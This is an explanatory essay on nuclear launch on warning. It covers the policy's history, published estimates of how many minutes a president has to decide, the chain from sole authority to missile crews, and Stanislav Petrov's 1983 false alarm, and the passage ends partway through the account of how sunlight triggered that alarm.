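# Launch on warning and human judgment in nuclear decisions that last minutes

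## What is launch on warning, and where did it come from?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any incoming warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and then decide whether to retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Since 1979, the US nuclear war plan has included an option to launch before impact, and remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar option. Launching on warning saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in the ground, but a leader has to decide within minutes, from sensor data alone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

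American officials usually call the option "launch under attack", but the two terms have been used inconsistently. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified records, noted a common distinction in which launch under attack meant waiting until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the sensors' report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, instead defined it as a launch after warning and before first impact, which is the same as launch on warning.

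### Why silos create the pressure

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in a silo stays in one place. Concrete and steel protect it from a near miss, but they protect it less well as the attacker's aim improves. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, sets out three conditions under which a leader would have to choose between firing weapons and losing them. Warning must show that the weapons are under threat, there must be no way to move them to safety, and the leader must be able to order and carry out a strike before the incoming warheads arrive.

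Silo missiles meet all of these conditions. A submarine on patrol does not, because an attacker cannot find it, and if one did, the crew could take evasive action. Bombers at known bases are easier to hit than submarines, but with enough warning their crews can fly them away without committing anyone to an attack.

The United States would still have its submarines if it lost its silos, so the pressure to launch on warning depends on how badly a president thinks the silo missiles are needed. Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, thought this pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. The missiles' targets gave Cold War planners another reason to hurry. In the 1960s the chief targets of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, were some 600 "time-urgent" Soviet bomber bases and missile sites.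 This was a counterforce plan, one aimed at the other side's nuclear weapons and their command, and such a plan achieves much less if the enemy has already launched its weapons.

### What the sensors see

Two kinds of sensor detect missile attacks at different stages of flight. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines during launch. Ground radars, in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, detect the missile in mid-course, once it has climbed into their view. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group, the first warning radars of the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a Soviet ICBM attack, and the satellites that followed in the early 1970s gave nearly thirty.

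Neither a radar alarm nor a satellite alarm proves by itself that an attack is under way. Early in the Nixon administration, Lawrence Lynn, a defence analyst on the White House staff, reported that half of the initial alarms from one type of radar, which bounced its signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. He expected the new satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year.

The American safeguard is a rule called dual phenomenology, which allows officers to assess an attack as real only if two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, both indicate one. Something that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not affect a radar. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas once called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". But that argument covers only sensor errors. The well-known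 American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from elsewhere in the warning system, the first from a test scenario that someone had loaded into it and the second from a faulty computer chip.

The rule also takes time to follow. According to the early figures, waiting for a radar to confirm a satellite report used up about half of the missile's flight time.

### The first ten years, 1959 to 1968

In 1960, President Eisenhower approved the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war. It provided for retaliation and for pre-emptive strikes if intelligence indicated that the Soviets were about to attack. Military planners found it unacceptable to absorb the first blow, but the United States was unlikely to get intelligence good enough to justify pre-emption. Electronic warning made it possible to launch after detecting an attack but before the enemy's weapons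 landed, an option known as launch on warning.

Histories of launch on warning usually begin with Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who briefed Eisenhower on 3 June 1959. They quote a line from his memo in which warning would provide the time to ready American missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". The full memo, *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age* (Wiesner, 1959), is more cautious. Wiesner wanted to use electronic warning to get bombers into the air, ready the missiles and wake the officials who had to authorise a response. The decision itself would depend on a "bomb alarm", a network that reported the first nuclear explosion. He thought this would leave time to fire because the Soviets could not make all their missiles land together, and he expected them to arrive over half an hour or more.

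So Wiesner's missiles would launch before they were destroyed but after the first warhead had exploded somewhere, which is not launch on warning in the strict sense. Burr counts him as a supporter of a launch-on-warning capability. That is fair, but it can mislead, because Wiesner's trigger for launching was a detonation and not warning alone. Wiesner also expected the urgency to pass. Once the country had hardened or mobile missiles that fired quickly, he wrote, warning would only supply some time for decision, "if that is in fact needed".

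A year later, the planning board of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, was openly doubtful. Fifteen minutes was hardly enough time to assess the situation, decide and pass on an order. The board questioned whether American doctrine would ever permit the launch of missiles, which were "irrecallable" unlike bombers, on the basis of a warning system alone. Like Wiesner, it wanted a bomb alarm.

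Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, left conflicting evidence of his views on launch on warning. In November 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, transmit an order, and launch every bomber on alert along with some of the Atlas missiles then in service. Burr doubts that this was feasible, since crews could not fire an Atlas quickly unless it was already fuelled and on alert. Yet a witness later recalled McNamara's fury at General Bernard Schriever, who had argued for infrared warning satellites because they would make launch on warning possible. McNamara told Schriever that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story rests on one man's memory, but it fits McNamara's decision in August 1962 to turn down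 the satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important to him.

The Minuteman missiles arrived anyway, and because they burned solid fuel, they did not need fueling before launch. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first twenty could all be launched within thirty seconds once they were on normal alert.

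By 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, feared a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from flying out. According to SAC's official history for that year, the planners judged a doctrine of firing on warning to be "the best military answer" to this threat but "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have weakened the president's control. They expected the objection to fade as sensors improved and decision procedures got faster, and noted that safety rules and crew checklists would have to change.

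### Practice runs ahead of policy

The warning satellites went into service in the early 1970s. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later became a well-informed critic of launch on warning. He recalled practising it "a hundred times" as an officer, and described the whole force and its command system as geared to the timing it required.

Senior civilians were meanwhile discussing launch on warning as a future possibility. At the arms control talks of 1970, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told his Soviet counterparts that firing on "possibly fallible" sensor readings would be very dangerous. To reassure them, he cited the defence secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. Paul Nitze, a hawk on the same delegation, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he feared that the growing vulnerability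 of Minuteman might force the country into it. Harold Brown, another delegate and a former secretary of the Air Force, wrote to the White House in 1971 that the United States could fairly easily acquire the capability by the middle of the decade, apparently unaware of how much of it the country already had.

Brown argued that it would deter a Soviet attack. If Soviet planners thought the silos might be empty when their warheads arrived, attacking the silos would look "relatively risky and unattractive". Deterrence only requires the other side to be unsure, and officials came to value the uncertainty for its own sake. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, who headed the arms control agency, called a launch-on-warning posture "accident prone". Henry Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning.

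In 1978, when Brown was Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, his department studied the option. Its analysts agreed that a credible ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence, but they rejected it as a way of keeping the ICBM force effective if deterrence failed. The president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass to someone else almost at once. The analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter ..." Brown went ahead with launch under attack, but only as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

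The option appeared in a new edition of the war plan, and Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House security staff objected at once. American warning was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, he wrote. He also objected that the planners had aimed the option largely at Soviet silos that would be empty by then, and that if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy the warheads of the second. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his memo probably reached no one beyond his boss. His two objections about targeting look stronger than the one about warning, because they hold even when the warning is true. The false alarm of November 1979, a few weeks later, both supported and weakened his objection about warning, since false data reached the screens but the sensors showed that it was false.

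### What the date 1979 refers to

Writers often say the United States adopted launch on warning in 1979. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives that date and adds that from then on Minuteman missiles were "required to launch" within thirty minutes of reliable warning.

Launch before impact formally entered the war plan in 1979. A SAC paper of 3 December 1979, which Burr published, places a launch-under-attack option in SIOP-5D, the edition of the plan that took effect on 1 October that year. The option was a prepared strike with Minuteman missiles only, which a president could order or decline, and the published records contain no requirement to launch. The capability was not new, according to Blair and the 1978 study, which apparently found it already operational. Planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option in the 1980s.

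In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts rated the chance that the command system could assure a launch under attack as "extremely low". In one of their scenarios, the strikes on that system came only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface.

### Having the option and relying on it

Both presidents who wrote the option of launch on warning into policy also said they would not rely on it. Carter signed his directive on nuclear employment in July 1980. Odom and Welch (1980) had sent the final draft up for approval that May in *Nuclear Employment PD*. The draft kept the policy "not to rely on" launching nuclear weapons on warning, but the same sentence ordered planning to give leaders that option, especially with vulnerable ICBMs. Odom recommended the directive even though he had tried to have the option removed the previous autumn.

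Ronald Reagan replaced that directive with his own, dated 19 October 1981 in the Reagan Library's finding aid *NSDD-13* (2011). In the new directive, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, Reagan likewise declined to rely on launching "in an irrevocable manner" on warning, but he wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what he would do. Bombers were to be ready to take off on warning because they could be recalled.

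A state that relies on launch on warning must fire before the warheads land, because it could not retaliate adequately afterward. A state that merely has the option can lose its silos and still retaliate with its submarines. This difference determines how many weapons a state buys and where it puts them, but it matters less to a president deciding over the telephone. Even keeping the option open requires missiles that are ready to launch, crews trained for speed, and someone to ask the president for a decision before the warheads land.

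Chambers and colleagues reported that administrations had continued to say they did not rely on launch on warning. In place of "launch on warning" and "launch under attack", Chambers and colleagues used "employ before destruction", because it describes the kind of time pressure accurately and lacks the older terms' "conceptual baggage". The phrase clearly describes a planner's problem, that a weapon is about to be destroyed. But it leaves out the word "warning", and Smith, Nitze and Odom had objected to the risk that a warning might be false.

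The Soviet side of this history is much less well documented. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet officials at first ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were not good enough, and Blair argued that it became central to their posture once the sensors improved.

At the end of the Cold War, the United States took part of its nuclear force off alert. On 28 September 1991 the commander of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) supervised the stand-down of its bombers, tankers and older Minuteman II missiles, as he recalled in SAC's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). The rest of the Minuteman force stayed on alert, and the United States kept the option to launch it before impact. Reagan's directive remained in force for six years after the Soviet Union dissolved, until Bill Clinton replaced it. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Orders Revised Nuclear Weapon Policy* (1997)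 described the replacement as the first full rewriting of the directive.

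## How many minutes does a president have, and what uses up the rest?

A missile from a silo in Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. American officers spend the first part of that time working out what the sensors have detected and getting the president on the line. They need the last part to send out the order and launch the American missiles from their silos. The time in between is the decision window, and most published estimates put it at ten minutes or less.

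*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by the former Minuteman officer Bruce Blair, follows a Russian attack from launch to impact and gives a time for each step. The timeline is a private researcher's unofficial reconstruction, so its times are best read as approximate.

### From launch to impact

Blair called the moment of the Russian launch H, so H+4 means four minutes later. At H+1 an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the missiles, whose engines burn for four to seven minutes. The data go straight to warning teams at several command posts. These include the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, and Strategic Command, which took over the nuclear force from SAC. The Pentagon's war room, formally the National Military Command Center, also gets the data.

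By H+4 the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They also brief their own commanders. If their confidence is medium or high, the next five minutes are spent reaching the president and dialling in whichever advisers answer.

In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command has one minute, from H+9 to H+10, to describe the threat to the president, go through the possible responses and their consequences (mainly how many Russian civilians would die), and recommend a response.

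The president can then deliberate until H+17. Giving the order and proving that it comes from the president takes half a minute. By H+20 the war room has put the order into a standard message, about half the length of a tweet, and transmitted it. The missile crews need two more minutes to authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals. The missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence from H+22 to H+27, when the first Russian warheads land.

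Only the silo missiles have to meet this deadline. In the same timeline, American submarines begin firing at H+35 to H+40, after warheads have started exploding on American soil. Bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. A president who lets H+17 pass can still use the submarines, as long as someone is alive to give the order and a working communications link carries it.

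### The arithmetic of the window

The decision window is the time to first impact, minus the time it takes to brief the president, minus the time it takes to carry out the order:

27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes

Ten minutes pass before the president's decision window opens: one to detect the launch, three to assess it, five to reach the president by conference call and one to brief him or her. Another ten are needed after it closes: three to give and transmit the order, two for the crews to act on it and five to launch all the missiles from their silos. Faster sensors would save little time, since satellites already detect a launch within a minute.

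The warning teams can confirm the attack only during these seven minutes, although one might expect confirmation to come earlier. They must wait for ground radars to detect the missiles, between H+10 and H+15, before they can confirm the attack and update their predictions of where the warheads will land. When the head of Strategic Command starts describing the options at H+9, only the satellites have detected anything. The requirement for two kinds of sensor to agree would be met, at best, as the president begins to deliberate and, at worst, two minutes before the deadline.

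A president could wait for the radars to report before considering a launch. If they reported at H+15, the president would have two minutes left to decide (27 − 15 − 10). Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, noted that under this pressure a president might order a launch before the ground systems could add any information. The two-sensor rule limits what officers may conclude, but the president alone decides whether to launch.

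### Why the estimates differ

Blair's estimate varied. He told The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have "at most 10 minutes". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of Congress, gives the president less than ten minutes, and Responsible Statecraft (2021) gives under seven. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

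The widest gap is between two estimates on the website of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nongovernmental group that works on nuclear risks. Both come from researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Andrew Brown gave a president "at most twelve minutes", a figure he took from a 2012 report by Global Zero, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) gave the president "at best 2-3 minutes". According to a notice on the paper, the center produced it independently and NTI had not verified it.

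Brown started with a flight of thirty minutes and subtracted only the launch process, two minutes for an ICBM or twelve for a submarine missile. That left eighteen to twenty-eight minutes for warning, briefing and decision together, of which he thought the president could get at most twelve. Lewis also subtracted the time needed to establish that an attack was under way and was not a false alarm. His answer is close to what Blair's timeline gives if the president waits for the slowest radar report. Much of the disagreement between Brown and Lewis may therefore be about whether confirming the attack uses up some of the president's minutes or happens before they start.

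The time needed to carry out the order is also in dispute. In 1975 Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. According to the National Security Archive, analysts at McDonnell Douglas allowed eleven minutes for the crews and another four for decoding messages and transmitting the launch command. The crews had once needed only six minutes, but the Air Force had set the interval at eleven so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. Blair thought the eleven-minute figure was already out of date, and that by the early 1970s a crew needed three minutes at most.

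The table puts these figures into Blair's sum. Except for the first row, the results are simple arithmetic and not anyone's published estimate.

| Assumption | First impact | Time to brief | Time to execute | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timeline | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| President waits for radar until H+15 | 27 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the first missile has to get away | 27 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
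| RAND's seven minutes to high altitude | 27 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| McDonnell Douglas's fifteen minutes | 27 | 10 | 15 | 2 |

The third row matters because H+17 is a soft deadline. Blair calculated it by working back from the departure of the last missile, so a president who gave the order at H+20 would still launch some missiles before the first impact. The remaining missiles would be lost only if the incoming warheads arrived on time and hit their silos.

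"Seven minutes" is a reasonable middle figure for one scenario, but small changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Estimates of two minutes and twelve minutes are both defensible, though with twelve a president could at least ask some questions and wait for radar data.

### Submarines, cruise missiles and gliders

A missile from a submarine near the American coast could land in about fifteen minutes, half the flight time of one from Russia. With the other terms unchanged, the sum becomes:

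15 − 10 − 10 = −5 minutes

Even if the president gave the order as soon as the briefing ended, at H+10, the first American missile would leave its silo just as the first incoming warhead landed, and the last missile would leave five minutes later.

The easiest step to shorten is the five minutes spent reaching the president. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join the call as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, though, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer in the war room would probably bring in the president immediately. If the president joined at H+4 and had a one-minute briefing, the window would rise from minus five minutes to zero, or to five minutes if the aim were only to launch the first missile.

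While the call is building, progressively more senior officers can look at the data and decide that nothing is happening. Bringing the president in at H+4 leaves more time for a decision, but the president hears only a first impression. The warning teams' three-minute initial assessment is even harder to shorten, because doing so makes a false alarm more likely to reach the president. The war room's step could be shortened a little, since Knight-Boyle reported that the war room could transmit an order within one minute of receiving it.

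Despite the negative number, the silos might still be intact after fifteen minutes, because the first submarine missiles might be aimed at Washington and the command posts, as in the 1981 Pentagon scenario. Chambers and colleagues considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time. If Russia fired from its submarines and silos simultaneously, the first warheads would arrive at H+15, two minutes before the end of Blair's window. Aides would meanwhile be trying to get the president to safety, so the briefing might take place in the bunker under the White House, in a helicopter or in the back of a car.

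Cruise missiles could leave the president no time to decide before they hit. They fly under power through the atmosphere and do not produce the huge plume of a ballistic missile launch. Blair expected that stealthy ones fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected. The president would then learn of the attack from the explosions, and the United States would have absorbed the first strike before it could respond, whether or not it had meant to. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Pentagon was looking for ways to detect and track such weapons but was many years from being able to do so.

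With hypersonic gliders, the president might have as many minutes as before but would learn less during them. A rocket carries the glider up, so satellites can still detect the launch, but the glider can change course after it separates. Knight-Boyle pointed out that warning teams would probably be unable to predict its target. The president might not know whether it was heading for the missile fields or the command posts, where a strike would create pressure to act quickly, or for somewhere else. Knight-Boyle thought the rational response would be to wait and see where it landed, but she doubted that every leader would do so in a crisis. Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead present a similar problem, because no early-warning sensor can identify which kind is on board.

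An attacker could also target the satellites. In 2024 American lawmakers warned about intelligence that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Without the infrared satellites, radars would make the first detection at about H+10 instead of H+1. If every later step took as long as before, the briefing would end at H+19, and the window for a Russian ICBM attack would be 27 − 19 − 10, or minus two minutes. Losing the satellites would itself be a very ambiguous warning.

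### Who is allowed to judge

In the first ten minutes of Blair's timeline, officers on the warning teams judge whether the data look like an attack, considering the international situation as well as the sensor readings. Their commanders can agree or disagree. A report of no confidence ordinarily means nobody wakes the president. Chambers and colleagues described a series of calls among officers and advisers, many of which end without involving the president because the participants conclude that the warning is false.

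The president eventually joins the emergency conference call. Greg Weaver, a former senior official for nuclear strategy on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that it becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference" once the president wants to talk about strike options. The duty officer in the war room runs the decision conference, which is held to select, authenticate and communicate an order.

It is less clear who else would be on the line. The secretaries of defence and state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and several regional commanders are all supposed to join. According to Blair, some of them had failed to get through in time in exercises and in real events, and the rest would only listen unless the president asked for their views. Blair also thought that the head of Strategic Command might skip the formal channels and ring the president's mobile phone.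 Kehler and Weaver disagreed, saying that the war room contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the president to a secure line. A private call would leave the president with one adviser whose job is to present strike options.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This power, known as sole authority, requires nobody else's consent, and the Congressional Research Service noted that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, described his job as giving advice. Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command for a launch. The Defense Department reaffirmed sole authority in a report to Congress in November 2024.

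The short deadline explains the speed of the launch procedure better than it explains the president's sole authority, though critics often blame it for that authority. Lewis said in a podcast quoted by Responsible Statecraft that there are "no votes" because the whole system has to work in the time that a launch under attack allows. But the National Security Council put presidential control into writing in 1948, more than a decade before either side had ICBMs on alert. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* traces the practice to Truman's wish to limit his generals. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have this decision, and that "History had given him this power."

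Blair wrote for the Arms Control Association that the launch procedure has two reasons behind it. It keeps the decision out of military hands, and it lets the president respond quickly. He recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the procedure dated from the early 1960s and was a response to the flight times of the new missiles. Those missiles took away most of the time in which a president might have consulted someone before using sole authority to launch, though they were not the source of that authority.

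The time limit also narrows the president's options. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase, the "football", that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. After Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense to use in a hurry, the military cut them down to a list that a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can reject everything on the list and wait, or ask Strategic Command to draw up a new plan. But a new plan needs at least a quick legal review, and Weaver said that only small strikes could be ready at short notice. With seven minutes left, a president would in practice have to pick a prepared strike or wait.

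### The people who only check the code

After the president decides, nobody is responsible for checking whether the decision was right. An officer in the war room asks the president to read a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president, but it does not unlock any weapons or show whether the attack is real. The secretary of defence may help confirm the president's identity, but the officer can do this alone. Blair described the office that sends the order as a boutique shop for launch messages. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

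The order that reaches the crews is about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes needed to authenticate the message and unlock the missiles, but not the reason for the launch. Two officers in an underground launch centre compare the order's codes with those in their safe, enter the plan number and turn their keys together at the stated time.

Even if a missile crew refused the order, it would probably change nothing. A squadron of fifty missiles has five crews of two, and any two crews can launch all fifty by turning their keys, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused. A submarine launch reportedly needs the captain and three other officers, so a refusal there could have more effect, but those officers know no more than the missile crews about the reason for the order.

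Blair's own experience shows what a crew would be thinking when a launch order arrived. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled a night in Montana during Nixon's presidency when an emergency message from the Pentagon told his crew to prepare to fire. The two men took out their keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs to brace for the blast of Soviet warheads, and waited for the order. Hundreds of hours in simulators had taught them to expect the order, and a full-scale nuclear war after it.

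In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a launch officer. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that an order to launch "came from a sane president", a question this arrangement leaves open. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) gives a broader version, in which he also asked whether the order was lawful and legitimate. Hering later explained that he had assumed there must be some check on one man's whim. The Air Force forced him out for asking.

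The codes give a crew good grounds to believe that an order came through the proper channel, which answers part of Hering's question. They cannot show that the president was sane, that the order was lawful, or that any missiles were on their way. American military law requires service members to disobey an illegal order, but an underground crew has no information that would help it recognise one. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, said that people lower in the chain of command presume that orders from a competent authority are legal.

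The duty to refuse therefore falls on the few senior officers who speak to the president or have access to the warning data. If a president called unexpectedly and asked for a nuclear strike, Kehler said he would expect the officer to say that more information was needed and to get other people on the line, rather than to say no. He thought it implausible that anyone would simply comply, though he admitted it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service likewise expected legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal.

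This safeguard depends on time. Feaver distinguished between cases in which the president wakes the military and cases in which the military wakes the president. In the first, officers can ask questions for as long as they like. In the second, the warning is already the reason for using nuclear weapons, and every question uses up part of the seven minutes. An order based on a false alarm would probably look lawful to the officers receiving it and authentic to the crews carrying it out. The warning officers and the president are therefore the main protection against such an order, since they are the ones who can still ask whether the attack is real.

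Officials have occasionally tried to add their own check. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, was so worried about Nixon's state of mind that he told officers to bring any nuclear order to him or to Henry Kissinger first. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, Milley asked officers to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle pointed out that the people lower in the chain did not have to follow either request.

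### Is launching the default?

Chambers and colleagues objected to how timelines like Blair's present the decision. The usual diagram runs from attack to assessment to options to launch, with everybody trying to reach the next step as fast as possible. They thought the president and advisers could instead go back and forth several times between assessing the situation and considering responses, because each new piece of information may change which response makes sense. They also noted that a launch is possible but "not prescribed as the default option", even after warning of a large attack.

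Some evidence for this came from inside the system. Officials had recently rewritten the scripts for the emergency conference to make it sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation. They had also trained the people who run the calls to encourage discussion, and had prepared the president's military aides to help. Exercises no longer concentrated so heavily on an all-out attack. Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, agreed that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, and that current policy allows one to ride out an attack.

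They are right on the formal point, and Blair's timeline does not contradict them. It shows when a president would have to give an order for the ICBMs to leave their silos in time, and a president who stays silent at H+17 has broken no rule. But a procedure that leaves the choice open can still strongly favour one option. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quoted, endorsed the view that American policy is "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". "Invariably" is too strong, since no president has had to make this decision, but the timeline does show the pressure. The president hears a list of strikes and a recommendation before the radars have confirmed anything, and, unlike the option to wait, the option to launch the ICBMs expires within minutes.

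The argument about repeated consultation is weaker when a president has only minutes. Chambers and colleagues wrote that the process may be highly iterative "especially when there is less time pressure". Their description is probably much better than the simple diagram for a regional war, where a president has hours or days. Blair's seven minutes allow perhaps one return to the evidence, when the radar report comes in, and if it comes late there is hardly time to discuss it. Chambers and colleagues also acknowledged that the conference system has to allow a quick decision when the missiles are about to be lost.

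The military staff practise constantly, but Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president had had minimal exposure to the process. Since the end of the Cold War, senior officials with other demanding jobs had generally not made preparing for it a priority. In the shortest scenarios, they would be working from a voice or video call without the visual aids that officials get for a hurricane, although the Pentagon had begun developing a display tool by 2019. Chambers and colleagues warned that even policymakers who were good at deciding under pressure might find the call's language and procedures confusing if they had not prepared.

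## What happened in the Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then that it had launched four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Within about five minutes he correctly told them it was not. Sunlight reflecting off clouds above a missile base in Montana most likely caused the alarm.

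Petrov later became famous as the man who saved the world. The main facts of the night are fairly well established, but it is less certain that he prevented a nuclear war, because that depends on what others would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people's recollections. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it. Petrov gave his best-known interviews in 1999, 2004 and 2013. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) called the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

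The alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy new Pershing II missiles in Europe. As Fischer wrote in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 monograph for the CIA, Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs that the Americans were preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

### A satellite system in its first year

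Petrov's bunker, at Serpukhov-15, received data from a group of satellites called Oko, Russian for "eye". Soviet ground radars gave the leadership fifteen minutes' warning at most, and the designers of Oko hoped to extend this to about thirty by detecting launches from space.

Each Oko satellite followed a long elliptical orbit that took it from 1,200 to about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe, where the American missile fields were visible at the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the designers chose this angle because a rising missile seen from the side stands out against black space instead of bright clouds. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud also has to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and water vapour and carbon dioxide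 in that air absorb most of it at the wavelengths the sensors probably used. But the same air hid a missile until it had climbed at least ten kilometres, which delayed detection by about a minute.

The Soviet military had formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, although Russia Matters reports that the system was not fully ready. A full constellation had nine satellites, and Podvig counted seven in operation that September.

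Petrov knew the system's weaknesses better than most duty officers. He was deputy head of the department that wrote its algorithms and spent most of his working time adjusting the software. He also regularly commanded the centre for twelve-hour shifts. A 2004 interview printed in the Sun Journal credited him with writing the emergency instructions he was supposed to follow that night.

### Five launches

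About 120 people, 80 technicians and 40 officers, were in the bunker when the siren went off. A large red screen lit up with the word "launch". In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov*, which marked the thirtieth anniversary, Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that he sat unable to move for a few seconds. A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile. Reports of a third, fourth and fifth followed, and the computer changed its alert from "launch" to "missile strike".

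People on the control room floor jumped up and looked towards Petrov's post on a mezzanine. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong.

There was one other way to check. Oko satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, so operators could look at the picture from the sensors as well as at the computer's verdict. They told Petrov they saw no missiles. (BBC News described these people as "satellite radar operators", but the satellites detected infrared light and carried no radar that could have spotted a launch. They were almost certainly the operators whom Podvig described as making the visual check.)

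Petrov then phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned. His 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the Washington Post is the earliest of the three. Peace Magazine summarised it beside its reprint of *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). In that version, the crew spent fifteen seconds "in a state of shock", and Petrov made his judgment less than five minutes after the alert began.

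The ground radars could not yet have helped Petrov when he made his report. If a missile from Montana takes about thirty minutes to arrive and the radars give fifteen minutes' notice, they would detect it only about fifteen minutes into its flight. Petrov reported at least ten minutes before that point and then had to wait. He told the BBC that after twenty-three minutes he realised nothing had happened. In the Sun Journal's account, he waited fifteen.

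### How sunlight became five missiles

When the alarm sounded, Cosmos 1382, the satellite watching the American missile fields, was close to the highest point of its orbit. Forden and colleagues worked out its position and found that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have pointed at the sun.

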